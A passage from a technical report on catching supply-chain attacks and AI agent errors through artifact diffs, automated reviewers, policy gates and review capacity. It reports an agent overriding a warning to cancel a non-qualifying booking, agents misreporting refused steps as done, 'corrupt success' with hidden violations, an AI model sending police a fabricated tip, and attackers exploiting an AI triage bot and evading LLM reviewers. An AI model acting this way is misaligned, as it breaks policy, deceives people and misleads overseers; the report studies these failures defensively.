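Detection therefore took 14 minutes and deprecation just over eight hours, during which npm counted about 4,000 downloads. Deprecation adds a warning to a version but does not delete it, and Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, found that the file was still available afterwards.

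StepSecurity's system reacted to differences between the release and earlier ones. GitHub Actions had published the earlier releases, but a user account published this one by hand, without a provenance attestation and with a new install script. Plate, of the security company Endor Labs, describes the same differences and says the company detected the release by comparing it with the preceding version. An install script or a missing attestation is suspicious only when earlier releases were different.

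The choice of baseline matters even in this simple case. Plate shows the registry data for 2.3.0 beside that for a nightly build, an automatic test version from the same day. The nightly build had an attestation and contained 18 files, while 2.3.0 contained 20, so a diff against the nightly build would have included at least two more files. It is less clear whether the stable release 2.2.3 had an attestation. Likhith writes that all earlier legitimate releases did, but Cline writes that versions from 2.4.0 onwards "now include" them. A rule that compares stable releases only with each other might therefore not have reported a missing attestation.

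Comparing the release with the repository would also have exposed it, because the new line was not in Cline's source code. Cline later downloaded every npm archive it had published since 21 December 2025, compared each one file by file with the matching commit, and found no other unauthorised version.

It is well established that the attacker published with a stolen npm token. Cline says the token was exposed through a weakness in an AI bot that sorted incoming GitHub issues, which is probable but not proven. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline acted only when Khan made it public on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong token, leaving the exposed one active. Cline says the attacker used this token eight days later. Cline is in a good position to know, and its explanation fits the dates, but its account includes no direct evidence of the theft. OSV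 mentions only a compromised token, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that it was unclear who was responsible or what they wanted.

### False alarms from missing provenance

A package manager can automate part of the comparison that exposed cline@2.3.0. pnpm, an alternative to npm, has an optional setting that blocks any version with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier version had. Trusted publishing counts as the strongest evidence, followed by provenance, then no evidence at all.

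Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tried to install the latest versions of 1,997 npm packages with this setting on. pnpm blocked 16 of the 1,000 most popular (1.6%) and 76 of 997 recently updated ones (7.6%). One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 popular failures because other packages depend on it. A maintainer published this security fix by hand for users of an older major version. Newer versions already had provenance by then, so pnpm treats the fix as a possible takeover.

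The setting also misses most attacks. Of 1,654 compromised npm packages, only 289 (17.5%) had published any such evidence before the attack, so the rest had none to lose. The 95% interval for this share is wide (6.5% to 43.9%) because a few large campaigns dominate the data.

pnpm users have asked for each release to be compared only with others of the same major version, which would let semver 6.3.1 through. It would also have let through one of the two malicious versions of Axios, 0.30.4. The attacker's release followed 0.30.3, which the maintainers had published by hand from the same account without provenance. The two releases look the same on the evidence that pnpm compares, so its rule refuses both and the narrower comparison accepts both. Santos-Grueiro found no variant that could distinguish a recent hand-published fix from an attack.

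### The xz backdoor

xz is a compression tool whose library is part of most Linux systems. In early 2024, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained a backdoor that could let an attacker run commands on a computer through ssh, the standard program for remote login. It came from a maintainer known as Jia Tan, who had spent about three years gaining the project's trust. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, discovered it in March while investigating why ssh had become half a second slower.

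The backdoor's malicious program was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The build code that activated it was only in the release archives, according to Freund's disclosure on the mailing-list site Openwall (2024). Anyone who built xz directly from the repository got a clean library, but many Linux distributions built it from the archives.

Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by a Debian developer, examines whether a careful packager would have noticed the backdoor. Comparing the release with the previous one would have shown a new build file called build-to-host.m4, which is normal for projects that use Autotools, an old and widely used build system that generates such files automatically.

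Comparing the release archive with the repository would also have shown build-to-host.m4, but as one of many differing files. Release archives of xz include generated files so that users do not need Autotools. In 5.8.1, a later, clean version, the four largest of these files add more than 63,000 lines that are not in the repository, while build-to-host.m4 adds 274. According to the audit, nobody could have detected the backdoor this way with reasonable effort.

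Differences between archives and repositories are common elsewhere too, so an alarm for every difference would go off often. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) found that 24.9% of updates to popular packages contained files or lines that were missing from the repository. On npm, the figure was 44.3%. In a small sample of 28 Java packages, *On the Variability of Source Code in Maven Package Rebuilds* (2026) found 23 with at least one source file that was missing from the repository.

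The diff is much shorter when build-to-host.m4 is compared with the file Jia Tan adapted it from, which is in gnulib, a public collection of shared code. A message on Openwall (2024) made this comparison the day after the disclosure. The malicious copy has fewer than 30 added lines, and its serial number is 30 instead of 3. But a packager would have had to know that the file came from gnulib and to compare every other generated file with its original.

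Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, suggests comparing the finished libraries instead of the source files. The method has three steps:

1. Build xz from the release archive.
2. Build it again from the repository.
3. Compare the two copies of the library byte for byte.

Harmless generated files cause no false alarm here, because they produce the same library. The comparison works only if xz builds reproducibly, as it did in all 17 snapshots of the Nix collection that Malka tested.

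Malka tried the method on the malicious version and got two identical libraries, because the backdoor targeted Debian and Fedora. Its build code stayed inactive on NixOS, the Linux distribution based on Nix. When Malka changed one setting to activate it, the libraries differed. The copy from the archive was 48 kilobytes larger and contained an extra function that belonged to the backdoor. This is the most convincing answer to which comparison would have worked, but somebody would have had to run it under the conditions the attacker was targeting, which the article's title doesn't mention.

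Two builds from the same archive would have matched in any case. Guix, a package manager similar to Nix, can check its own builds against a user's. But both start from the same release archive, so either both contain the backdoor or neither does, according to a message on LibrePlanet (2024), a host of free-software mailing lists.

Projects can also make the archive itself reproducible, so that anyone can regenerate it from the repository and get the same bytes. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) argues that auditors could then spend their time on the source code instead of generated files. The database project PostgreSQL already makes its archives reproducible, according to Malka, but each project has to adopt the practice separately.

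### A lockfile diff

Generated text is also a problem for reviewers of ordinary updates. Suppose notes-api also uses Axios, and a maintainer asks an agent to update Fastify just after the attacker publishes the malicious Axios 1.14.1. The agent changes one line of the manifest, from "^5.6.0" to "^5.8.0". It then deletes the lockfile and generates a new one, which changes the versions of Fastify, Axios and 30 other packages.

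For each of these 32 packages, the lockfile has a new version number, download address and hash. A text diff prints the old and new lines, six per package and 192 in all. The malicious Axios release also requires plain-crypto-js, a package that installs malware (Desimone, 2026, *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*). This adds roughly eight lines, which the reviewer has to find in a diff of about 200 lines, many of which contain long strings of random characters.

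A parsed comparison reads both lockfiles as lists of packages and reports only how the lists differ.

| Kind of change | Packages |
|---|---|
| New version from the npm registry | 32, including Fastify and Axios |
| New package | 1 (plain-crypto-js, required by Axios, with an install script) |
| Removed package | 0 |
| Same version with a different hash | 0 |
| Download address outside the npm registry | 0 |

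A program can normally reject any update with an entry in either of the last two rows. A reviewer still has to decide whether to accept the new package, but can now see the question to ask: why does a small update to a web request library need a new package that runs code during installation?

The lockfile contains a hash of each package but not its contents. If the attacker had put the malware directly into Axios, the table would list only 32 ordinary updates. To find the malware, somebody would have to download the old and new versions of Axios and compare their files.

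### How well automated reviewers judge a diff

Few teams could read every diff of every dependency, so researchers have tested whether programs and language models can do it. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Detection of Malicious Package Updates in npm*, Wyss, Tassio and colleagues (2025) gave language models the differences between consecutive package versions. They first compressed the code and removed repeated parts, which made the input 95.4% smaller on average than the whole package. The best model flagged all 209 malicious samples and 8 of 2,000 ordinary updates.

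These results are impressive, but only 46 of the malicious samples were real updates. The other 163 were copies of well-known packages with malware added. All came from public collections, so the models may have seen some of them in training. Wyss and colleagues cite an estimate of 15 npm updates a minute, or 21,600 a day. At that volume, a rate of 8 false alarms in 2,000 would produce about 86 a day across the registry.

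*How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 tools on whole packages instead of diffs. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers could find honest mistakes in 174 pull requests from Python projects, each linked to a defect that the project later fixed.

| Reviewer | Material | Harmful cases found | Harmless cases flagged |
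|---|---|---|---|
| Best model in Wyss and colleagues | Diffs between npm versions | 100% | 0.4% |
| IntelGuard in Guo and colleagues | Whole npm packages | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog in Guo and colleagues | Whole npm packages | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI in Guo and colleagues | Whole npm packages | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Best agents in Pereira and colleagues | Pull requests with a known defect | About 33% | Not measured |
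| Gemini Code Assist in Pereira and colleagues | Pull requests with a known defect | 8.1% | Not measured |

IntelGuard and SocketAI use the same language model. IntelGuard first retrieves examples of known malware for the model to compare with the package, whereas SocketAI prompts it to assess the code alone and then critique its own assessment. How a team sets up the review can evidently matter as much as which model it uses.

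The difference between malware and honest mistakes matters most for agents. Malware often collects data and sends it to a stranger, and Guo and colleagues found that tools detect this combination much more easily than the collection alone. An honest mistake, such as a discount applied to the wrong items, has no such pattern. Pereira and colleagues' figure covers only defects that a language model had judged visible in the code, which makes the result look worse for the reviewers. However, they attributed each defect to the last pull request that touched the faulty lines. That pull request is not always the source, so some of the defects the reviewers missed may not have been in the code they reviewed. The agents also used GPT-5.2 and smaller models, and newer models probably do better.

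About 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it found few of the known defects. Judging a reviewer by how sensible its comments sound is therefore risky. Pereira and colleagues recommend using review agents to help people, not to decide on their own what gets merged.

Guo and colleagues estimate that code analysis tools cannot detect 21% of the malware in their collection, largely because it consists of install commands in package.json, which the tools do not examine. The extra line in cline@2.3.0 was such a command. Comparing package.json fields between versions would have found it easily, so a simple parsed diff can complement a much more sophisticated scanner.

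Attackers can also disguise their code. Wyss and colleagues found that mild changes designed to confuse the models were enough to evade detection. *Beyond Prompt Injection* reports that one reviewer rejected an average of 98.3% of readable malicious updates. When the researchers scrambled the code, another reviewer, SkillSpector, still blocked the attack effectively, but it also rejected all 20 legitimate updates scrambled in the same way, so it may have been reacting to the scrambling itself.

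Compiled programs are even harder to compare, because a reviewer first has to translate them back into something readable. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (Udeshi, Putrevu and colleagues, 2025) added three pieces of malware to six open-source projects and had models summarise the differences. The models' sensitivity scores for malicious and harmless functions differed by 3.0 points, which suggests that the scores could help an expert decide where to look first.

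Comparing releases has had at least one clear success outside the laboratory. In March 2026 Desimone, who works at the software company Elastic, spent an afternoon building a monitor for the 15,000 most popular packages on npm and PyPI. It downloaded each new release, compared it with the previous one and asked a language model whether the change was malicious. Three days later it flagged Axios 0.30.4 as malicious. It had raised no false alarms, though Desimone had tuned it on a single earlier attack and set it to report only high-confidence cases. Datadog, a monitoring company, started a larger system with a similar design and found that better models cost more and that large diffs caused difficulties.

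### Expected changes and damaged baselines

A diff shows that something changed, but somebody still has to judge whether it should have. If Cline's owners had decided to install a companion tool with their agent, the diff would have contained the same line. The line was wrong because they had not approved it. Conversely, semver 6.3.1 looks suspicious because it lacks provenance, but a maintainer published it in good faith.

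A list of allowed changes lets the owners make this judgement earlier, when they can think calmly. For example, they might require separate approval for any new install script. Like npm's list of approved scripts, the list needs protection from the agent's edits.

Damage that is already in the baseline does not appear in the diff. If somebody had accepted cline@2.3.0 as normal, a diff against a later version with the same install script would not have shown that script as a change. The malicious test files in xz were in the repository, so a comparison with the repository showed only the build code as different. Lockfiles can also preserve damage. Santos-Grueiro notes that pnpm 10 checks a package's evidence only when it chooses a version, so it keeps a version already in the lockfile even if it would otherwise refuse it. Later versions of pnpm recheck the lockfile.

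Comparing an artifact with an older, carefully reviewed baseline as well as the latest release can reveal damage that several small updates have introduced. Diffs against the older baseline are longer, though, and slower to read.

### Artifact comparison in the four test cases

Comparing an artifact with the previous release can reveal mistakes in its source. If an agent moves notes-api to a vulnerable version of Fastify, a parsed diff contains the new version number, which a program can look up in a list of known vulnerabilities. An invented package name appears as a new dependency. Comparing the artifact with the repository reveals neither mistake, because the repository contains them too.

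The previous release is often the more practical baseline for detecting a bad build. At TanStack, the attackers' code would have been new in all 42 packages, so a reviewer could have found it by comparing releases, without repeating the build. The repository is a less useful baseline when a project compresses or compiles its code. Neither baseline helps much if the poisoned cache also affected the earlier release and the reviewer cannot read the built code.

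Comparison works best when a release contains a small, unexpected addition. Both cline@2.3.0 and the malicious versions of Axios had one that was absent from the previous release and from the repository. An archive left over from an agent's earlier experiment would usually differ from the previous release in more places, and some of the differences might look like normal development. The repository is the better baseline for such an archive, since it should contain all of the intended changes and none of the experimental ones.

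A wrong record has no artifact to compare, but the owners of a database can compare copies of the database made at different times. This works well for records that should no longer change, such as last year's invoices. If an agent alters the totals in 200 of them, a comparison with a backup made before the mistake will show all 200. A table that changes often is much harder to check. The Philadelphia police tip form is supposed to produce new entries, so the false tip would have appeared as one more among the genuine ones.

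## Checking what a change means before it takes effect

A rebuild, an attestation and a diff can all look right even when the change is wrong. For example, an agent working on notes-api might move Fastify to a release with a known security hole. Similarly, an agent with permission to cancel airline bookings can cancel the wrong one, and the log will still correctly show which agent did it and when.

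To catch errors like these, somebody has to write a rule about the content of a change, such as "no version with a known vulnerability" or "no cancellation of a ticket that doesn't qualify". A gate applies the rule before the change takes effect. If the gate blocks a bad change, the detection delay is zero and nothing spreads downstream.

### A gate on an airline booking

Much of the evidence on gates comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer service for a fictional airline and another model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools for reading and changing bookings. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result. The cancellation tool checks that a booking exists, but not whether the policy allows the cancellation.

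Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call such tools policy-permissive. They define a gate as a function:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → allow or reject

The gate runs after the agent requests a write and before the tool carries it out. It reads the database but changes nothing. It does not use a language model, so the same request and the same data always give the same decision.

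Suppose a customer asks to cancel a booking and the agent agrees.

| Part of the check | Content |
|---|---|
| Proposed call | Cancel booking R1 |
| Current database state | Booked three days ago, economy class, no insurance, all flights running |
| Policy rule | Cancel only if the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline has cancelled a flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance |
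| Decision | Block, because none of the four conditions holds |

The agent receives the reason for the block instead of the tool's usual reply. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) describes a task much like this one, in which the agent then explained to the customer why none of the four conditions applied, and the benchmark counted the run as a success. If the database had listed R1 as business class, the gate would have allowed the same call.

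The gate's decision does not depend on what the customer says. In one τ²-bench task, a customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, agents handled this customer correctly in all 16 runs with the gate, and in at most one of 16 without it.

### How much the gates helped

Reddy and colleagues ran gpt-4o-mini, a cheap model from 2024, on all 50 airline tasks, five times each. In 78% of its failures, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error. They call these silent wrong states, and each is a case of latent corruption.

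The team then put four gates in front of the same tools. Successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose by 19.2 points, from 18 of 130 runs to 43. Success also rose by 5 points in the other 24 tasks, but that could be chance. Since the group of 26 includes only tasks where the agent tried something the gates forbid, the 12.4-point gain over the whole benchmark is a better guide to what a user could expect.

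Two-thirds of the runs on those 26 tasks still failed. A gate can stop a wrong write, but the agent still has to find the right one. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs.

The team also compared each blocked write with the reference solution, the sequence of actions that the benchmark treats as correct. The table gives the results for the four gates.

| Rule | Writes blocked | Blocked writes that the reference solution also avoids |
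|---|---|---|
| Cancel only bookings that qualify | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Price and remove bags according to the policy | 42 | 2 (5%) |
| Never change the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation rule, the only one of five candidate rules whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage rule was wrong 40 times out of 42, and because a gate always decides the same way, it would have kept blocking the same legitimate changes until somebody corrected it.

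Gates add little when the tool already enforces the policy. In τ²-bench's online shop, the cancellation tool rejects any order that is no longer pending. Adding a set of gates in the shop lowered success from 62.5% to 57.8% on eight tasks, largely because a bug blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. Owners who control their tools can put the rule in the tool instead of adding a separate gate.

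The gates also blocked writes proposed by a stronger model, gpt-5.2, in 43 of 250 runs, and its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6% with the gates. The team ran this test only once and the true gain could be close to zero, so the result is weak evidence that newer models need gates too.

### A second test on the same airline

Zhang and colleagues tested a gate on the airline tasks with other models and their own rules. The model Qwen3-235B converted the airline's policy into 16 rules. These rules gave the right answer in 32 of 33 test cases that the researchers had written by hand.

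The same model then worked through the 50 tasks twice under each of four conditions. It always had the policy document, and in three of the conditions it also received the rules another way. A write counted as wrongful if the reference solution did not include the same write with the same details.

| How the rules reached the agent | Successful runs out of 100 | Runs with a wrongful write | Completed writes that broke a rule |
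|---|---|---|---|
| Policy document only | 39 | 54 | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown with each record | 52 | 38 | 4 |
| A warning that the agent could override | 49 | 44 | 8 |
| A gate | 54 | 35 | 0 |

With so few runs, the differences in success between the last three rows could be due to chance. The last column shows a clearer difference between them. An agent could override the warning by repeating its request, and did so for eight writes that broke a rule. In one run, it acknowledged that the booking did not qualify, then wrote "I will proceed with the cancellation as a goodwill gesture".

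The researchers tested whether the gate would block legitimate work by applying its rules to the 49 writes in the reference solutions. The rules blocked none of them, but the result is less convincing because the researchers had already adjusted two rules after comparing them with the same solutions. They had changed one to let customers swap one New York airport for another, and had removed a condition from the other that stopped customers from cancelling a trip they had partly flown.

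With the gate in place, 35 runs still contained a wrongful write. All of those writes obeyed the rules, but the agent had either entered a wrong detail in a permitted change or made a permitted change that the task did not call for.

For another model, Qwen3.6-35B, nearly all the errors were of this kind. Without the gate, it made a wrongful write in 57 of 200 runs but broke a rule in only seven, so the gate had little to catch. Adding the gate raised success from 73.0% to 75.5%, a difference that may be chance. How much a gate helps therefore depends on which mistakes a model makes, which a team can learn from its own logs before writing any rules.

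### A correct result reached the wrong way

Checking only the final database can also pass a run that should fail. Suppose two agents, in separate runs, cancel the same booking for a customer who has insurance. One looks up the insurance, while the other takes the customer's word for it. The final databases are identical, so both runs pass. But the second agent was right only because the customer told the truth, and it will also cancel for the next customer who lies about insurance.

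Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this corrupt success. They examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on the airline and online shop tasks in τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the benchmark counted as successes contained a hidden violation. When violations counted as failures, the share of tasks that a model completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24%.

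The violations include improper actions, false statements to customers about a price or the policy, and questions that the agent never answered, so these figures do not measure damage to databases. GPT-5 judged all the transcripts, including its own. The researchers reviewed 131 cases by hand and also found flaws in the benchmark, such as runs that succeeded only because the simulated customer behaved oddly. The lower figure, 27%, would still be a lot of improper runs for a test to miss.

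A gate that inspects writes cannot detect a false statement to a customer, because the statement changes no record. But it can require the agent to take certain steps before a write, as the rule about reading a record before changing it does. This may explain some of the rule's apparent mistakes. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as false if the reference solution makes the same write, even if the agent had never read the record. Some of those 20 blocks may have stopped an agent that was about to get the right result by guessing.

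*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that cover whole sequences of actions. One rule allows an agent to cancel a booking only after confirming that the customer has not flown any part of it. Another requires the refund amount to come from the booking record, so the agent cannot make up a number. A language model drafts the rules from the policy, and people then check the policy clause by clause to make sure every enforceable clause about changing data has a rule.

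Before acting, the agent writes a plan, and a program tries to prove that the plan obeys the rules whatever the tools return. For example, the program rejects a plan that checks the age of a booking but not whether any segments have been flown. A monitor then checks each action as the agent proposes it. If the monitor blocks an action, the agent can use the plan to find an alternative, which addresses the problem of agents repeatedly running into the same rejection.

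Four models using this system broke no rules on 207 tasks from three benchmarks, and their success rate was on average 1.7 times that of the best alternative. The absence of violations was almost guaranteed, since the monitor blocks violations of the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. The higher success rate is more informative, because blocking violations does not by itself complete a task.

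The rule about flown segments is the condition that Zhang and colleagues removed. Both teams worked from the same fictional airline's policy, and one found that the benchmark's own solutions contradict the condition. Careful people can evidently derive different rules from the same written policy, and real company policies are unlikely to be clearer.

### Checking a manifest as the agent writes it

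Wrong source code usually enters through a text file, where there is no booking tool to put a gate in front of. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) describes a gate for manifests, the files that list a project's dependencies. Agents often type version numbers they remember from training, and newer releases may since have fixed security holes in those versions. *YUL* calls a dependency stale if its manifest entry does not lead to the newest release.

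YUL is a small program that runs inside the agent's harness. It works in five steps:

1. The agent tries to save a manifest, or runs a command that would add a dependency to one.
2. YUL holds up the write and extracts every dependency from it.
3. It looks up the newest release of each package in the registry.
4. If an entry is stale or the package does not exist, it blocks the write and returns a message with the correct version.
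5. The agent tries again, and YUL checks the new attempt in the same way.

Suppose the agent writes a Python manifest with three lines. The first pins numpy to 1.26.4, although 2.5.4 is out. The second requires a pandas version below 3, which excludes the newest release, 3.0.6. The third lists numpyfast, a package that does not exist. YUL blocks the file until the agent has corrected all three lines. It would accept "pandas 2 or later", since that range includes the newest release.

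Sharma and colleagues wrote 60 programming tasks around popular packages, ten for each of six ecosystems. The instructions asked for a feature and never mentioned a dependency. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each did every task three times with YUL and three times without it, for a total of 720 runs. The totals in the table vary because the researchers excluded runs in which the agent wrote the feature without using the package.

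| Ecosystem | Opus: stale without YUL | Opus: stale entries corrected with YUL | DeepSeek: stale without YUL | DeepSeek: stale entries corrected with YUL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 29 of 29 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 29 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 5 of 6 | 19 of 30 | 22 of 22 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 2 of 2 | 3 of 23 | 1 of 1 |
| npm | 0 of 9 | None stale | 0 of 8 | None stale |
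| PyPI | 0 of 21 | None stale | 0 of 23 | None stale |
| *All* | *42 of 146 (29%)* | *39 of 42 (93%)* | *54 of 139 (39%)* | *52 of 54 (96%)* |

The problem occurred mainly where agents relied on memory. A GitHub Actions workflow lists the ready-made steps it uses, each with a version, and no standard command fills these in. Both models entered outdated version numbers every time, such as version 4 of a step that had reached 7.0.1. For npm and PyPI packages, they mostly used commands that fetch the newest release, so a JavaScript project like notes-api would have gained nothing in this test.

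This also shows why checking install commands isn't enough. Suppose an agent types an old version of Fastify into package.json and then runs npm install without naming a package. A check that reads only the command won't see the package name or version. Sharma and colleagues describe an earlier gate of this type, by Bagmar and Saraf, which blocks commands to install misspelled, non-existent or vulnerable Python packages. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks its makers tried, but it does not check manifests such as package.json. An agent can also edit and commit the manifest without running an install command, leaving the installation to the next person.

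### What YUL does not guarantee

YUL can miss stale dependencies, although Sharma and colleagues present it as a guarantee that agents never use them. In their own results, two stale entries got through because they were in a part of the Rust manifest that YUL does not read. Manifests written as programs, such as Python's setup.py, are harder to check because no parser can find every dependency the code might add. A stale dependency can also get through when a version range includes the newest release but the lockfile specifies an older one.

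DeepSeek did not recognize the releases YUL recommended, and in 11 runs it treated YUL's message as possibly planted to manipulate it. Two of those runs never reached the newest version. Opus never treated the messages this way, probably because its harness labels them as coming from the user's own settings. Gate messages therefore need a clear, trustworthy source, especially as agents get better at ignoring planted instructions.

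In the remaining failure, Opus chose an older version on purpose for compatibility. This shows a weakness in the rule, because the newest release isn't always the right one. For example, when Fastify 6 comes out, YUL would block the range "^5.6.0" in the notes-api manifest and push the agent towards a major upgrade that might break the project.

The newest release may also be malicious. For about eight hours, the newest version of Cline was the unauthorised 2.3.0. An agent that pinned Cline to the safe 2.2.3 during that time would have received a message to use 2.3.0 instead. Some teams wait a few days before adopting any release, whereas YUL requires the newest. A gate that checks each version against a database of known vulnerabilities would fit the aim better.

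The check for invented package names is better supported. When the researchers told Claude Code to add a non-existent package without looking it up, as a hostile instruction might, YUL blocked the edit. But the check works only until somebody registers the name, and it would have missed react-codeshift, which spread through instruction files.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

No check stopped the false homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, although the model had instructions meant to prevent harm. The instructions forbade it to buy anything, give personal details, log in, open an account or make destructive submissions, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

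The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time, but the page contained no description of the killer.

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September. Anthropic therefore took 72 days to detect the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

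The police probably could not have written a rule to block the tip. The case was real and open, and the form exists so that strangers can send in information the police do not have. Nothing in their database could show that the sighting never happened. Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that a program can check against the current data and the proposed call, and a program cannot tell from these whether a witness statement is true.

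Anthropic was in a better position because it didn't need to know whether the tip was true, only that a test should not send forms to a police department. A gate in the harness could have blocked every form submission to a website outside an approved list. That rule is cruder than "nothing destructive", but it doesn't rely on the model's interpretation, and Haiku may well have considered a helpful-sounding tip harmless.

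A better instruction might not have been enough. Fortune reports that, in a separate incident, an Anthropic model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the wrongful submission of a sensitive form as one of four types of unintended behaviour, and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. The company has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its monitoring. This is a very broad gate that also blocks any legitimate test that needs the live web.

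### Errors nobody foresaw

The main objection to gates is that their rules cover only the errors somebody thought of. In Philadelphia, the list of forbidden actions was sensible but left out the one that mattered. In 35 airline runs, the agent damaged the database without breaking a rule. The shop's 10% discount on the wrong items would also get past any gate whose author had not considered how the discount could go wrong.

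Gates are still worth having because they remove known errors with little code and computation. The airline gates are short pieces of code that make no extra model calls and work the same way with any agent. A single rule about cancellations produced almost all of the gain for gpt-4o-mini. Gates can also stop past errors from recurring. After the TanStack attack, GitHub made its build cache read-only for untrusted jobs, which is in effect a gate against one way of causing a wrong build. npm's rule against running unapproved install scripts would have blocked the line added in cline@2.3.0.

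Owners can also list what an agent may do and forbid everything else. This prevents errors nobody has imagined, as long as they require an action that is not on the list. But somebody has to extend the list whenever the agent needs to do something new, and a permitted action can still have the wrong content.

A less obvious drawback is that a gate can make the wrong decision if the database already contains undetected errors. If an earlier agent wrongly recorded booking R1 as business class, the gate will allow the cancellation and the log will look normal. Zhang and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulated office projects, where a gate tracked which steps the agent had finished. The share of runs that succeeded fell from 98% with accurate records to 41% with about two false entries per run.

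Gates can also cause silent failures. In the same simulated projects, a smaller model often failed to notice that the gate had refused a step, and after 70 of 86 refusals it replied as if the work had been done. The researchers fixed this by telling the model about the refusal immediately, after which none of 89 refusals led to such a reply.

Letting a language model make the gate's decisions is also risky. On PM-Bench, which tests whether an agent recognises the right moment for a planned action, a model-based gate blocked about 22 actions per run, including 17 that were correct. Success fell from 63% without the gate to 55% with it.

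Owners can run a gate's rules over old logs to find many of these faults before switching it on. Zhang and colleagues did this with 200 earlier airline runs by gpt-4.1-mini. The rules would have blocked something in 48 of the runs, and 44 of those 48 contained a wrongful write. A rule as bad as the baggage gate would have stood out in such a test without blocking any customers.

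## Detection when many agents write at once

A gate can decide in a fraction of a second. Most other checks take longer, and many of them end with a person reading something. When hundreds of agents write to the same projects, four quantities determine how much damage gets through:

- the rate of changes, or how many the agents make per day
- checking capacity, or how many of those changes people and programs can check per day
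- detection delay
- the rate of spread, or how many new users, builds or agents pick up the change per hour

Detection delay depends partly on how fast agents make changes and how fast reviewers can check them. Suppose agents at a company make 120 changes a day and reviewers can check 100. The queue grows by 20 a day, so after 30 days it holds 600 changes. A new change then waits six days for review, so reviewers find errors later even though they are as careful as before.

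If nobody can use a change until a reviewer has checked it, the queue only slows the company down. If changes go live first, errors spread while they wait:

exposure = rate of spread × (detection delay + response time)

Response time is how long it takes to stop the spread after somebody has found the error.

### More changes than reviewers can read

Agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% over the same period. These figures don't measure how many of the changes were important or good.

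There is no matching count of available reviewers, but data from individual companies show that reviewers are under strain. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% in a year. Significant lines per change merged by a person rose by 106%. If both figures applied to the same changes, reviewers would have about three times as many lines to read per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

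*Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises a working paper by Fiona Chen and James Stratton that covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time to approve one rose by 56.1%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, so reviewers seem to be coping, though more slowly. Firms had also moved staff from writing code to reviewing it. However, Woodruff notes that firms that pay for this kind of analytics may be unusually disciplined. Latent corruption also does not produce a bug report until somebody notices it.

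Hiring more reviewers may not help much, because 82.8% of the reviews came from people who already knew the code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also find in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that human bottlenecks cancel much of the gain from AI. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means extra AI output is a poor replacement for missing human work.

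The evidence from open-source projects is less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. Another person reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for pull requests with detectable AI use, though this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight. For accounts that merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, usually with automation, the review rate fell from about 50% to less than 30%. It fell less, to about 40%, in repositories that were active throughout the period.

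Reviewers in these projects also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code. By mid-2026 the rate was 36% of its early 2024 level for changes that used AI and 46% for the rest. A fall of this size suggests that reviewers are reading less closely, though better code might also need fewer comments.

### Fast detection and slow action

The unauthorised release cline@2.3.0 illustrates the exposure equation. npm counted about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline deprecated the release, or roughly 500 an hour. A monitoring company had flagged it after 14 minutes. If somebody had withdrawn it then, there would have been about 120 downloads (500 × 14/60), 97% fewer.

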